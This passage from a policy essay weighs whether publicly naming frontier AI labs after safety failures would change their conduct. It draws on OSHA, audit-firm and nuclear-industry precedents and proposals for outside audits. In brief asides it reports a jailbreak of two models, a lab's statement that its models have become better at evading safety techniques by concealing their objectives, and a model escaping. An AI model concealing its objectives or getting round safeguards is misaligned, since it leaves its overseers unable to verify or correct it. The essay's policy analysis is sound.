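| AI safety grades and accusations | Non-profits | Public documents | Staff, customers, officials | More questionnaires answered, little else | Unknown | Eight at most |
| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim, then OpenAI | An admitted break-in | Officials, staff, other labs | More disclosure, conduct unverified | Unknown | A handful |

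Publicity changed conduct most clearly where an official could follow it with a fine or an inspection. The evidence is weakest for industries with only a few firms. Naming may have less effect there, but three auditors or eight labs are also too few for a statistical comparison, so researchers could miss a real effect. The closest case to a small industry in which a penalized firm's peers clearly improved is paper-making within a single state, where the regulator had imposed a fine.

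### The arithmetic of small numbers

In Johnson's 2017 draft, OSHA made about 20 later inspections in the average group of peers within 5 km, and a press release led to 1.72 fewer violations per inspection. Inspectors therefore found about 20 × 1.72 = 34 fewer violations because of one release. If a lab has four peers and a regulator inspects each of them once, the same effect per inspection would mean only about 4 × 1.72 = 7 fewer violations.

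Johnson equated one press release with 40 inspections, or two for each peer in the group. At that ratio, a release that reached four peers would equal eight inspections. OSHA can't visit eight million workplaces, but a regulator could easily inspect AI labs eight times. Press releases are useful mostly because they reach firms the regulator has no time to visit, and there would be no such firms among a handful of AI labs.

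Labs would certainly hear that a regulator had named a rival, whereas many managers probably never saw OSHA's press releases. But the added benefit would be limited. Peers of firms just below OSHA's cutoff for issuing press releases averaged 2.36 violations. At that rate, even if all four labs heard the news and fixed everything, they would eliminate only about nine violations (4 × 2.36).

The harm each violation could do matters much more. Johnson cites an estimate that workplace injuries cost the United States $250 billion a year, or about $31,000 per workplace. A press release that prevented every injury at 20 average workplaces would save about $625,000 a year. Four labs would save as much on average if each cut its yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by about 0.016 percentage points.

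So naming a lab could be worth much more than naming a builder even if it changed very little, but nobody could observe a change that small. Johnson could count violations to see whether the releases worked. A regulator of AI labs would have to rely on near misses and broken rules, and some of those broken rules, such as leaving a risk tier out of a report, may never hurt anyone.

### Staff and recruits

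AI researchers have more bargaining power than most of the workers OSHA protects, and they have used it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week.

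The OpenAI letter also shows that staff do not always use their power to make a lab more careful. They overturned a decision by the board that was supposed to supervise the company, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

Resignations have mixed effects too. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. The prospect of losing senior researchers to a rival could make other labs careful, but his departure also left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic.

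The best examples of staff pressure after bad publicity are OpenAI's reversal on departing employees' equity and its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, though each had other possible causes. Nobody seems to have measured whether a lab has to pay more, or loses more recruits, after a scandal. Researchers could measure this if a lab shared its data on job offers.

Staff can also hurt a lab by passing information to officials or reporters, but this is riskier for them than for workers at a large factory. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey in which 59% of respondents believed they would be identified even if they reported a problem anonymously. That fear may be justified at a lab, where perhaps a dozen people know the details of a particular test.

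### Customers

The largest known boycott of an AI company was over political donations, not safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee that supports Donald Trump and $25 million to another that opposes AI regulation. In June 2026 the QuitGPT campaign said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

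If every one of those people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost 700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million a year, about what Anthropic now takes in each day. This estimate of the loss is high, because some of them probably used the free version and others never followed through.

The months after the Hugging Face intrusion give a rough idea of how customers react to a safety failure. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a slowdown and says the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He blames concerns about how long Anthropic kept customers' data, disappointment with several of its models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

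If he is right, customers moved towards the lab with the worst incident because its new model was good, but they did react to a problem with their own data. This fits the British finding that misconduct costs a firm most when it harms the firm's own customers. It is one commentator's reading of one quarter, though, and OpenAI might have grown even faster without the intrusion.

Business customers may be more demanding than individual subscribers, because a bank that buys AI can insist on conditions that a ChatGPT subscriber can't. In its filing to go public, Anthropic warned that a dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Lawyers list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that customers have done this.

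### Investors

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 suggests that the year's disclosures didn't deter investors. The sale came about six weeks after the company's latest report of an incident and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares rose on their first day as US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

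A rise in the share price on the first day of trading mostly reflects how low the company and its banks set the offer price. Investors already knew about the incidents and may have paid less for the shares because of them. Now that the shares trade, researchers can run an event study when the next incident becomes public, although they will need some months of price data first.

Bad publicity could cost Anthropic far more than a fine under SB 53. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. At the first day's closing price of $97, the company was worth roughly $1.6 trillion. If investors reacted as they did on average to British financial misconduct, the reputational penalty would be 1.41% of that, or about $23 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

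Anthropic's shareholders could lower its share price but could not replace its managers. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. A separate trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a sound governance body than an AI safety body.

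This arrangement protects managers both from shareholders who want more caution and from shareholders who would sack them for spending too much on it. Founders still lose money on paper when the share price falls. Each owns about 240 million shares, so a 1.41% drop would cost each of them about $330 million, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings.

Labs also need a great deal of money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. If investors came to doubt the company, they could charge it more for new capital. But they may prefer speed to caution. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the backers of billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

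### Governments as buyers and regulators

Two governments each publicly accused a frontier lab in 2026, for opposite reasons. California sued OpenAI over careless testing, and the federal government punished Anthropic for restricting what its models could do.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

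This publicity sanction had real force because the government was both the accuser and a major customer, but it didn't change Anthropic's policy. Rivals may have learned from it that strictness can lose them business, rather than anything about safety. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The same month, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's own AI platform. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, describes military papers asking for a model that would seldom refuse a request. OpenAI might have won this business anyway, but Anthropic's rivals must have noticed that the strictest supplier had lost its place.

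The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other labs could take over the work, but it could not have dropped all of them. Prosecutors had a similar problem with KPMG in 2005. A government that relies on labs for defence and for advice on AI can credibly threaten one lab but not the whole industry, so naming would work badly against a fault that every lab shares.

Officials can move quickly when they want to. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, writes that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about the jailbreak. This private tip gave Amazon more influence than its shares did. Like the workers' complaints to OSHA, the tip mattered because an official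 acted on it.

### Why naming might do more, or less, than it did for OSHA

A regulator could place inspectors inside every frontier lab all year. Executives also know one another. Several, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, appeared with President Trump after a White House meeting on AI in September 2026. A chief executive who must face rivals, officials and his own researchers after an adverse finding may well care about prestige, as the executives Fisse and Braithwaite studied did.

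Prestige may be enough to get a lab to switch on monitors it already has, but it is much less likely to get one to delay a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month. Suppose that delaying a launch by a month would cost a lab of that size a tenth of its monthly revenue, or $560 million. With a one-in-two chance of exposure and a $1 million fine, the lab would wait only if the reputational penalty, R, exceeded 560 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = $1,119 million.

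The British average, applied to Anthropic, would be a loss of $23 billion, which would easily be enough. But British investors imposed no measurable penalty when the victims were outsiders, and in that case R would be close to zero. Most of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as an attack on a power grid or an engineered disease, would hurt people who had never bought anything from the lab responsible. The benefit of naming therefore depends largely on whether customers and investors see a safety failure as a danger to themselves. They might, because a model that breaks into strangers' systems could also damage a client's.

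Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. A prospectus exists to protect investors, so the omission is not surprising. But this means the best-enforced disclosure rule a lab faces covers harm to investors, which is the harm most likely to be punished.

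Competition makes it riskier for a lab to be cautious. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz reads the filing as a promise to let outside evaluators into the company, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. If so, a lab that believes a pause would make it lose the race won't pause just to avoid bad publicity.

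Outsiders will also struggle to find violations, because the labs themselves may miss them. Anthropic said in its filing that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". An inspector at a lab might therefore depend on records that a model helped to write, whereas an OSHA inspector could see a missing guardrail.

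Getting attention is a different problem for AI labs than for small employers. A finding against a lab would certainly reach the press, but it would soon compete for attention with news about new models, lawsuits and share prices. Readers may also find it hard to tell a serious finding from a technical one, as Deloitte's clients apparently did with the second censure.

A penalty imposed after the worst accidents comes too late. Damage to a company's reputation can't cost it more than the company is worth, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Naming a lab could help prevent such accidents only if it followed a lesser failure, such as a skipped test or a model that escaped without doing damage. Most of the hazards that OSHA publicised had not yet killed anyone.

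### Naming after a verified finding

OSHA's press releases are the best support for naming a lab once an official has established a violation. Shimshack and Ward's results suggest fining the lab as well. The FCA's failed proposal shows how much opposition a regulator faces if it names firms before establishing a violation. An official finding would also have settled the Midas Project's disputes with OpenAI.

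The main difficulty would be slow investigations. The FCA's Starling case took 14 months. If California had opened an investigation when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and taken as long, it would finish in September 2027. By then most customers would have moved to newer models, though staff and officials might still care about the company's habits.

A regulator also needs rules clear enough to show when a lab has broken them. Gallagher describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. This could keep rules up to date without leaving them to the labs. However, labs that could choose among these bodies would have a reason to pick the most lenient.

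### Publishing what a lab fails to fix

Under a rule like the PCAOB's, a regulator would tell a lab about a weakness in private and publish it only if the lab did not fix it by a deadline. The audit firms' records offer some support for this approach. It would suit security flaws, because publishing one immediately could help an attacker.

A 12-month deadline would be much too long. Suppose a weakness creates a 1% chance a year of a $1 billion accident. Leaving it in place for 12 months has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with about $800,000 for 30 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes it, whether or not it has been fixed. Labs' security staff already work with deadlines like this.

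Under the PCAOB's version, firms can also wait for an inspector to find a weakness before fixing it, and their rivals learn nothing from it. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing every serious weakness after it is repaired and naming the lab, perhaps with milder criticism for quick repairs. Some labs would then dispute what counts as serious and lobby for secrecy, as audit firms may now be doing.

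### Confidential ratings by peers

A system like INPO's private grades for nuclear plants is attractive because labs could share details they would never publish. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already gives them somewhere to discuss safety, although it doesn't appear to grade its members. The private warnings about Irregular's faulty test environment show that labs can act on shared information without public naming.

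But AI labs compete with one another, whereas nuclear utilities mostly didn't. A lab that let a rival's engineers watch its training runs would give away its most valuable secrets, and rivals that agreed to slow down could face an antitrust case. The labs might also review one another leniently, as the large audit firms did before 2002.

INPO's grades had financial consequences because the utilities insured one another. If five labs shared the cost of a $1 billion accident equally, each would owe $200 million, so each would have good reason to want careless labs to pay higher premiums. Before insuring one another, the labs would have to trust one another's grades and persuade the Chinese developers to join. Even then, a lab could ignore a bad grade, as Peach Bottom's managers did.

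### Outside audits

Each of these designs depends on someone knowing what goes on inside a lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public documents can't provide this knowledge, because many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes giving independent auditors secure access to models, training processes, governance records and staff so they can check companies' safety claims. Brundage has a stake in the proposal because he works at AVERI, an institute that is building up this kind of auditing.

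Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best of current practice, leaves the auditor largely dependent on what the company provides. The next uses more private information and covers the whole company, and they recommend it soon for the most advanced labs. At the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. A lab that passed an audit today could therefore still have hidden something important.

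If the facts were audited, naming labs would be much more like the Chinese experiment, in which nobody could dispute whether a plant had exceeded its limit. But the history of auditing is less encouraging, as Andersen and KPMG showed. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent labs from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between labs and auditors. They also want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

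Auditors find it harder to stay independent when they have few clients. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients of equal size loses 0.1% of its fees when an unhappy client leaves, while an AI auditor with five equal clients would lose 20%. A levy on all the labs, paid to a body that assigned the auditors, would weaken the pressure to please clients. The PCAOB is funded by fees that Congress requires listed companies and brokers to pay, but political pressure has still shrunk its budget.

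Audits could also become a formality if labs write frameworks that are easy to pass, as Gallagher says Anthropic did. An audit deters through publicity only if people learn the result. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and labs publish summaries or redacted reports and give the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators. If the lab controls the redactions, it could remove the finding most likely to embarrass it. Requiring every summary to list unresolved failures would help, with a short delay for anything an attacker could use.

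Finally, they propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with stricter rules for health and defence. The Pentagon would be the most powerful customer to require them, but it has been asking labs for fewer restrictions. It might be more willing to demand proof that a lab can contain its models and protect their weights from theft, because failures there would also threaten the military.
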